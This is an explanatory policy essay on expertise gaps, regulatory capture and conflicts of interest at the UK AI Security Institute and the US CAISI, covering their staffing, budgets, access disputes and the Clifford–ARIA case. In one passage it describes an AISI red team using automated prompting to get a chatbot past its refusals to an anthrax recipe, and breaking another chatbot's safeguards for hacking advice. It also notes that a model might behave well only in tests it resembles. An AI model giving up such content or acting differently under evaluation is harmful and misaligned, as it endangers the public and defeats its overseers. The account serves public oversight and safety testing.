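# Expertise gaps in AI safety regulators and conflicts of interest from industry-trained staff

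## Why AI regulators rely on industry for staff and knowledge

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several governments have set up public bodies to oversee them. These bodies employ far fewer technical specialists than the developers do, and most people with the right experience have worked for a developer or will go on to work for one. The expertise gap is the difference between what a public body's staff know and what they need to know to check a developer's claims. Governments mostly try to close it by hiring former industry employees, borrowing current ones or asking companies for information. Any of these can give the companies some influence over the people who are supposed to check them.

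Suppose a developer tells an official that its new model is safe to release and gives her a report that testers who tried to plan a biological attack got no useful help from the model. That result depends on how hard the testers tried, which version of the model they had, and whether the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. An official who has never run such tests may not know to ask about these factors.

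To assess a model before its release, a regulator needs to know how companies train and test models. It also needs computing power, time to run its own tests, and access to the model, preferably in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. The developer has all of this. It employs the engineers who trained the model, holds the training records, owns or rents the computers and, unless a law says otherwise, picks the release date. Universities have some of the knowledge but much less of the rest. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study, Wei, Ezell and colleagues note that academic researchers lack the large-scale computing needed to work on large models and often depend on companies for it. A regulator that asks academics for a second opinion may therefore still be relying on industry's computers.

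A few public bodies do have staff who could question the report properly. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are testing institutes, which evaluate AI models but cannot compel a developer to do anything. A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The difference matters here because the best-staffed public bodies in AI are testing institutes. An institute sees an unreleased model because the developer agreed to show it. If the institute finds something alarming, it can warn the developer, ministers or the public, but it cannot stop the release. A regulator such as the European Union's AI Office can demand the documents, but it needs staff who can understand them.

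### Three shortages and the usual remedies

Public bodies can lack skilled people, information or legal authority, and arguments about AI oversight often treat these as one problem. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, nearly does this, though it leaves legal authority off its list. It describes regulators whose budgets are small beside the industry's research spending, who struggle to recruit because the private sector pays more, and who run into intellectual property rights when they want to see how a system works.

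Von Knebel's general argument is that the companies under oversight hold almost all the knowledge that oversight requires. A regulator without that knowledge cannot ask critical questions, but one that gets it from the companies comes to depend on them, and the dependence deepens the fewer staff and funds it has of its own. Regulators cannot avoid dealing with industry, but governments can choose the terms. Von Knebel wants governments to pay for in-house expertise first and then use several outside channels at once, so that no single one dominates. The argument is plausible, though the brief does little to measure the gap. It opens with a survey finding that most public-sector professionals cite a lack of skills, but that finding concerns the use of AI in government offices, which is a different job from judging a frontier model.

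Regulators can lack expertise, legal authority or information, and more of one does not always make up for a lack of another. A philanthropic grantmaker told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken existing rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the rules online, as with racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. The legal authority already existed in that case, so more of it would have changed little. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed less than it had about earlier models. Better engineers in government could not have supplied the missing facts, which a government can get only through the company's goodwill or a legal right to ask.

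Governments have several remedies, each of which helps with some of these shortages more than others. Direct hiring brings in people who have done the work, but they may also bring shares, friendships and habits of thought they acquired while doing it. A secondment is a temporary posting to another body, with a right or expectation of returning to the original employer. Canada, for example, aims to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service through an exchange programme.

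Outside expert bodies are cheap and quick to set up, but their value depends heavily on who sits on them. Von Knebel recounts that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI had four ethicists among its 52 members, and that its guidelines dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Under information sharing, developers hand over test results, documents or early access to a model, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Under delegated checking, the company's own employees, or a private firm that the company pays, carry out the check, and the public body reviews the results. This saves the most public staff but gives up the most control. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise in general can leave a regulator more dependent than before if the knowledge leaves with the expert.

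### What counts as regulatory capture

The danger in these remedies is usually called regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This is narrower than the common usage, which often covers any closeness between officials and companies. Under their definition, a rule that companies persuade officials to adopt is not capture if it benefits the public, and neither is a bad rule that a government writes without industry influence.

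Industry participation alone therefore does not meet the definition of capture. Wei and colleagues think some of it is inevitable and even desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing, both of which matter especially in AI. Reiss (2012) argues that calling a close relationship "capture" condemns it before anyone has looked at its benefits. Other researchers encourage regulators and industry to collaborate. Reiss's objection is fair when the term is used loosely, but it is weaker against the two-part definition, in which closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient.

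Defining the public interest is harder. In 17 interviews, experts gave Wei and colleagues 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the experts agreed much less on the rest. The legal scholar Kwak (2014) also points out, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, that a bad result does not prove the policy was bad, since policies only change the odds. Likewise, if the official in the example approves the model and nothing goes wrong, she may still have judged the evidence badly.

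Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test that requires intent and action by the industry as well as a bad outcome. They say anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They admit that this test will miss some real cases, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

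The definition of capture matters for staff who come from AI companies. A former company researcher now in government might sincerely share her old colleagues' view that some risk is small, and so argue for a weak rule. Because nobody at the company planned this, it is not capture on Carpenter and Moss's test, however bad the rule. The definition that Wei and colleagues use could more easily include it, and their examples of influence include a regulator who used to be a business executive and still identifies with people in his old trade.

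### Financial, cultural and information capture

Financial capture works through money or the prospect of it, including future jobs. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, collected fees from the institutions it supervised. According to Kwak, it seems to have courted them as customers by promising lax regulation, and it let one bank, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that its finances looked sounder than they were.

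Cultural capture makes officials more willing to accept a position when it comes from people they identify with, look up to or know socially, even without any payment or promise. Kwak recounts that in 2010, staff setting up a new US consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to a person he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Beyond this anecdote, Kwak cites laboratory experiments in which people trusted and rewarded members of their own group even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random. He concedes that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that such feelings decided a regulation.

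Information capture happens when officials depend on facts and analysis that a company selected. A developer might, for instance, tell officials about the benefits of its technology and leave out the risks. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes the opposite problem, in which companies give an agency more material than it can process because the law doesn't require them to filter it. In AI, withholding was the more common worry, at least in early 2024. Only one of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues mentioned overload.

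### What 17 expert interviews found

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They approached nobody who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI at the time. These came up most often:

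| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials see and withhold the rest | 9 |
| Status | Draw on the prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
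| Media capture | Influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |

The counts show what a small, hand-picked group thought important after seeing a list, not how often any of this happens or whether it works. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy amounted to capture at the time, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared regulation that was too weak, or no regulation at all. The older worry in economics, that big companies welcome strict rules because they keep competitors out, came up in only three interviews.

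A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The staffer also said that technical staff in congressional offices, some of whom companies pay for, make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This observation alone is not enough to tell whether the effect comes from industry influence or from people who understand a technology writing more sensible rules for it.

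Experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and AI companies in either direction. Some saw no major problem yet. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts outside the industry, and expected more staff to move between the two once there were rules to enforce. Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks, but no country or bloc in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there were hardly any such regulators to observe.

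### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

A conflict of interest is a situation, bias is an effect on judgement, and capture is an outcome in policy. An official who owns shares in the developer whose model she is judging has a conflict from her first day, even if every decision she makes is correct. She is biased if she gives the developer's evidence more credit than it deserves, perhaps without noticing. An official with shares may make a special effort to be strict with her old employer, while a colleague with no ties may be in awe of its engineers. A biased official may also lose the argument inside her agency, so the policy may still be sound.

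Most ethics rules address an official's financial interests and ties to particular companies. Divestment ends a financial conflict by having her sell her shares. Recusal keeps her out of decisions about a company in which she has an interest, and a cooling-off period bars her for a set time from working on, or for, a former employer or a company she oversaw. These rules do little about assumptions that a whole industry shares, because an official who steps back from one developer's file can carry the same assumptions to its competitor's. Many of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues thought that targeted measures against this problem, known as cultural capture, were largely hopeless. Ordinary conflict-of-interest checks may also be weaker in AI than elsewhere. One academic told them that government ethics offices often do not know the industry well enough to review its people's conflicts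 rigorously.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and agency in place of the old ones. Capture is weak when industry influence makes regulation worse than it could be but the public still benefits from having it. In the same book's closing chapter, they suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. The book's evidence comes mainly from older American agencies, so this is at best a reasonable starting guess for AI.

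Suppose lobbying led a regulator to let developers leave near misses out of their incident reports. If the remaining reports still revealed dangers, the capture would be weak and the sensible response would be to repair the rule. Capture would be more serious if industry pressure led the regulator to officially approve models that nobody independent had examined, because people might then trust those models more than they would with no regulator at all.

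## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring researchers from AI companies

The UK's AISI is one of the largest and best-funded government bodies that test advanced AI, and several of its most senior researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November during an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so its staff are civil servants, subject to the usual civil service rules on recruitment and conduct unless granted an exception.

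### Hiring without open competition

The AI Security Institute's leaders say they designed it "like a startup in the government". For recruitment, this meant a way to hire without the fair and open competition that normally decides who gets a civil service job. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute approached the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. The institute wanted to recruit people who were in demand with many employers and were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

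Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission piloted "class approvals" for AISI, agreeing in advance to a type of role and a way of assessing candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then choose individuals within those limits and report its choices afterwards. The commission was satisfied enough to raise the department's allowance and offer the arrangement to other organisations.

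The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the better-paid recruits. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers April to September 2025, lists 15 AISI appointments at the pay level of a director elsewhere in the civil service. They include the heads of testing and of alignment (research on whether AI systems behave as intended), a chief information security officer, and research and software engineers. All 15 are 24-month temporary appointments, and none is a secondment. The list omits lower-paid staff and anyone whose name the government withheld.

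Two years is a short time to build up a public body's knowledge. Some of these staff may get extensions or permanent posts, but the rest will need new jobs, and the employers who most want their skills include the companies they have been testing. For an AISI researcher, the prospect of a future salary may be a bigger conflict of interest than any shares they still hold in a former employer.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compete with AI companies on pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". AISI splits technical salaries into a base and a "technical talent allowance", pays a further 28.97% of the base into a pension, and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles. People who accept such a pay cut are probably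 less attached to industry money than their former colleagues. That offers some protection against financial capture, but does little about beliefs they may have picked up in their old jobs.

In mid-2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was a former head of OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By the end of November, Irving was no longer chief scientist, Leung had given up her full-time post, and de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors. Von Knebel's warning that knowledge is lost when borrowed experts leave also applies to experts hired as staff.

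### How many staff and how much money

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees". AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. AISI is better placed to count its own people, so the total is probably well above 100, and the newspaper's figure is probably closer to the technical headcount.

AISI reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, while The New York Times reports £360 million of government money. The larger figure looks like a multi-year total, since it would last about five and a half years at AISI's annual rate. A November 2026 Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts the annual budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. That ratio is roughly consistent with AISI's own figure,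 since £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, so it can run large experiments without asking a company for computers, though it still has to ask companies for their models.

### What the expertise bought

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. A department without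 its own specialists would have had to wait for someone else's assessment or rely on Anthropic's.

The New York Times watched an AISI red team, a group that attacks a model to see what it can be made to produce. Four researchers asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

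A model's refusal to answer a direct question is weak evidence of safety if skilled people can get around it in a few hours, and AISI employs people who can do that. AISI also measures what models can do when they don't refuse. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours or so a skilled human would need.

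AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and note that other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Most of this evidence comes from AISI or its department, and outsiders cannot tell how many flaws its staff missed. Still, hiring from AI companies seems to have worked for the narrow purpose of testing models.

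### What AISI cannot demand or publish

Skilled staff do not make up for AISI's lack of legal power. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. This arrangement is useful, but the companies decide how much to fix.

Accounts differ on how much AISI knows about how developers build their models. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if some companies discuss some of their methods with AISI but none routinely gives it training records. AISI doesn't specify which companies share what, so little can be inferred from its claim. A tester without training information can show that a model does something dangerous, but will find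 it harder to show that a model is safe, for instance because the model might behave well in tests only because it was trained on similar ones.

AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. Secrecy is reasonable for details such as how to make anthrax or exploit an unpatched security flaw. But if Parliament or the public suspected AISI of going easy on a company, they could not check by comparing what it found with what it published.

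### Shares, old employers and research partners

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the newspaper was reporting that its valuation could soon reach $900 billion. An early shareholder's gain would be smaller than that 225-fold rise, since each funding round issues new shares, but Hogarth still gave up a great deal.

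Hogarth has divested and no longer gains if Anthropic does well, but for a time he held both the job and the stake. Researchers arriving from AI developers may own shares worth far more than their AISI salaries. If a strict rule makes them sell those shares as well as take a pay cut, fewer of them will come. But if they may keep the shares, they will be testing companies in which they have a large financial interest.

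Leung's two government jobs gave her competing interests, in addition to any that came from her years at OpenAI. While she was AISI's chief technology officer, she also advised the prime minister on AI, first Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with work on economic growth as well as national security, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centres. A government that wants investment from AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Leung was advising that government while helping to run tests that might embarrass those companies.

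Holding both jobs also had an advantage, because someone who understood a worrying test result could take it to the prime minister. In September 2026 Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement does not mention any financial interests, so it does not show whether she had a conflict over shares.

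The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also have conflicts of interest as an institution. It has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models it tests. Joint work teaches AISI's scientists things they could not learn from outside, and it helps the developer with safety problems that it ought to be solving anyway. But scientists who share a project with a company's researchers depend on them for data and perhaps for their next publication. AISI found gaps in Gemini as it did in other models, so the partnership has not stopped it from looking. While so many findings stay private, it is impossible to judge whether the partnership affects how AISI words a finding or whether it publishes one.

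### Rules on interests and later jobs

AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Management Code applies to them. The Code says departments must require employees to declare to them any shareholdings they could advance through their official position. The department can then tell the employee to sell the shares or stay out of certain decisions. Neither the declaration nor the instruction has to be made public.

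AISI publishes the past employers of its leaders. Its careers page lists requirements on nationality and security vetting, but none on shareholdings. The Civil Service Commission publishes recruits' names, job titles and length of appointment, but not their previous employers. These sources show that Leung came from OpenAI, but not whether former OpenAI employees test OpenAI's models or what shares any of them own. AISI could disclose this with little effort by publishing a short register of interests and recusals.

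The Business Appointment Rules apply when officials and ministers leave for other jobs. The Civil Service Commission handles applications from senior civil servants and special advisers, and since August 2026 it has published monthly figures on how long they take. It may be unclear which AISI staff count as senior for this purpose. The commission classes people on its list of exceptions by salary or grade, so a research engineer may appear on it because of her pay without having a senior grade.

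Rishi Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both joined Anthropic after leaving Downing Street, and their cases show how the rules work. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith considers the decisions he had made in office and the information and influence he might offer the company. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* relies partly on the 14 months Sunak had spent without access to government information and partly on his assurance that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters. It acknowledges that it is hard to show that everything he knew was out of date.

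The argument that inside knowledge goes out of date applies only partly to AISI's staff. A departing tester's knowledge of a competitor's unreleased model will be out of date within months, but her knowledge of how AISI attacks safeguards will last longer, and it would be valuable to a company that wanted to do well in the next round of tests.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

The best-documented British conflict of 2026 arose at another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. Matt Clifford, its chair since 2022, had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, advised the prime minister on AI until 2025, and helped build the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced him as its managing director of international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins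 Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America and intended to remain ARIA's chair.

Officials had known of Clifford's plan for a month. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament that they learned of it on 31 July and assessed it under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. In August they agreed terms with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. The terms required Clifford to recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic and included safeguards on information he acquired at ARIA.

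Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan two days after the announcement. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the new job a "global lobbying role" and the combination a "clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

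Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. In a statement quoted in Jones (2026), *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, he said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The same article says ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so ARIA's chair was now working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said he had no part in those dealings and could not see them, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

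At the government's request, Clifford stayed on until 6 November under tighter terms. McDonald's letter extends his recusal to decisions about the wider AI sector that might, directly or indirectly, give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. It also bars ARIA and Anthropic from forming any new partnership before that date and requires ARIA to report every fortnight on how it used the safeguards. The terms therefore also burdened ARIA, which lost its chair's advice on part of its work and could not make a new agreement with a leading developer.

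Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). In his reply to Onwurah, McDonald summarised the process and the terms but did not reproduce the assessment or answer her question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve. He asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures.

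The case shows how one department handled a conflict of interest. Officials with a month's notice thought recusal was enough for a man who would chair a public funder of AI research and represent an AI company to governments. They reconsidered only after MPs objected in public, and MPs could object only because Anthropic announced the job. A conflict involving a less prominent official might not be reconsidered. The case is not evidence that Anthropic influenced AISI's findings, because ARIA does not regulate or test AI. It also doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, because no policy outcome that went against the public interest has come to light.

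### Whether voluntary access discourages criticism

AISI depends on developers' consent for early access to their models, so its director has a reason to soften a damaging finding or report it only to the company, even if nobody at the company has threatened to withdraw access. Outsiders cannot tell a softened finding from one that was mild to begin with.

AISI's published work rules out the strongest version of this worry, that it will not report bad news at all. But some of that news was easier to report than it seems. The Mythos evaluation found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, which was Anthropic's own reason for withholding it. Claiming that every leading model has gaps puts no company at a disadvantage. Breaking OpenAI's safeguards in six hours is a better test of independence, because that result contradicts what a developer wants customers to believe. In the anthrax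 demonstration, The New York Times agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, a sound precaution that also spared its developer bad publicity.

AISI has more freedom to test open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's cooperation. It found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

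On 30 November 2026 AISI published an unusually blunt letter to Burnham. Its directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. At least one developer did not resist this criticism of the whole field. The same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

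A harder test would be for AISI to advise publicly against a named company's release when the company wanted to go ahead. The findings above include no such case. AISI may never have had cause to give such advice, or it may have given it privately and the company took it. The milder worry, that dependence on access affects wording and timing, therefore remains plausible but unproven.

### The American request to test first

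In September 2026 AISI began to lose pre-release access to AI models, apparently for reasons unrelated to its criticism. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting AISI test it, although similar American bodies had the chance to do so. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told Byrne in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it had not lost access to every company's models at that point.

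Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the report when ITPro published its article, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

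The White House reversed its position within weeks, Butcher (2026) reported on 11 October in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Whatever its exact length, if the reports are right, AISI could not test Opus 5.5 until after its release, when a warning is less useful.

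On 12 October Narayan said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a speech covered by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some held at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations. Asked about the future, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

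The episode complicates the argument about criticism because nothing suggests that the White House or Anthropic was punishing AISI for a harsh report. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so a more deferential institute would presumably have lost access too. AISI therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers, most of which are based in the US, and no British rule on shareholdings or recusal can reduce that dependence.

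Access was still voluntary at the end of November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but did not require them to accept it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that compelling them would need legislation. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would give the institute bargaining power. A developer under pressure from Washington could still respond by launching later in the UK than elsewhere, leaving AISI to test a model already in use abroad.

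## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: expertise without legal authority

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing advanced AI models. It does much the same job as the UK's AISI with far less money, and in 2026 its own government caused it more trouble than the companies it tests did. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

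### What CAISI can ask for

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Under voluntary agreements, developers give CAISI's scientists access to unreleased models, and the scientists test them for dangerous abilities and tell the developers what they found. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* names five companies that work with CAISI: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

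Cooperation can get CAISI better access than an ordinary customer has. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI compared a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with American ones. They ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

But CAISI, like AISI, cannot compel developers, and federal agencies can ignore it too, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. An executive order of 2 June kept the arrangement voluntary. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the order called for a framework under which companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website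 about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely credited with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Like AISI, CAISI has therefore hired from a company it tests. Its mandate also creates a conflict, because the same small office has to look for dangers in American models and defend their makers abroad. It is industry's main point of contact in the government, and one of its tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

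The government did restrict frontier models in the summer of 2026, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer attributes the Anthropic decision to a struggle for influence among people the president listened to, including cabinet members, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the people directing the department's legal power did not need CAISI's evidence to use it. A company that wanted a different outcome therefore had more reason to lobby the White House than to build ties with CAISI's engineers.

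### How much money CAISI has

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026. It had given the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, both use a figure of about $15 million, which is one year's appropriation plus half the loan.

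Comparisons with the UK differ depending on whether they include the loan. Transformer's "almost six times" includes it, since AISI's budget is just under six times $15 million. The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth, which also appears in its November story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leaves it out. The loan was for two fiscal years that are now over, so one-eighth is probably the better comparison today unless other money has replaced the loan.

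Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people. This difference may help explain why OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

### What an adequate centre would cost

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the work that the administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, assigns to CAISI. It put the cost of a limited centre at $26 million a year. Such a centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it could do little with industry or international partners. An equipped centre, able to do everything in the plan, would need $84 million. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards.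 Running the evaluations and monitoring the field would take another $13.7 million.

Both totals depend mainly on staff costs. The Institute assumes a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to get a full cost of about $350,000 per person. The multiplier comes from the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST. The Institute then adds 10% for other overhead, and to that total it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

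If staff account for nearly all of the base, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and $26 million for fewer than 60. By the same calculation, the current $15 million would pay for about 33 people, which fits Transformer's staffing ratio fairly well. The calculation also leaves less than $6 million a year for computing at the equipped centre, which looks small compared with the public computing that AISI can use.

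The salary is the weakest assumption. The Institute uses the same figure for everyone, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, who would need special arrangements to be paid above the normal cap. The figure is also almost exactly AISI's maximum for most staff, and AI companies pay far more. Funding 185 posts would not guarantee that CAISI could fill them all with people able to question a frontier developer. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Like AISI, he wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty".

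| Annual budget | US$ million |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 10 |
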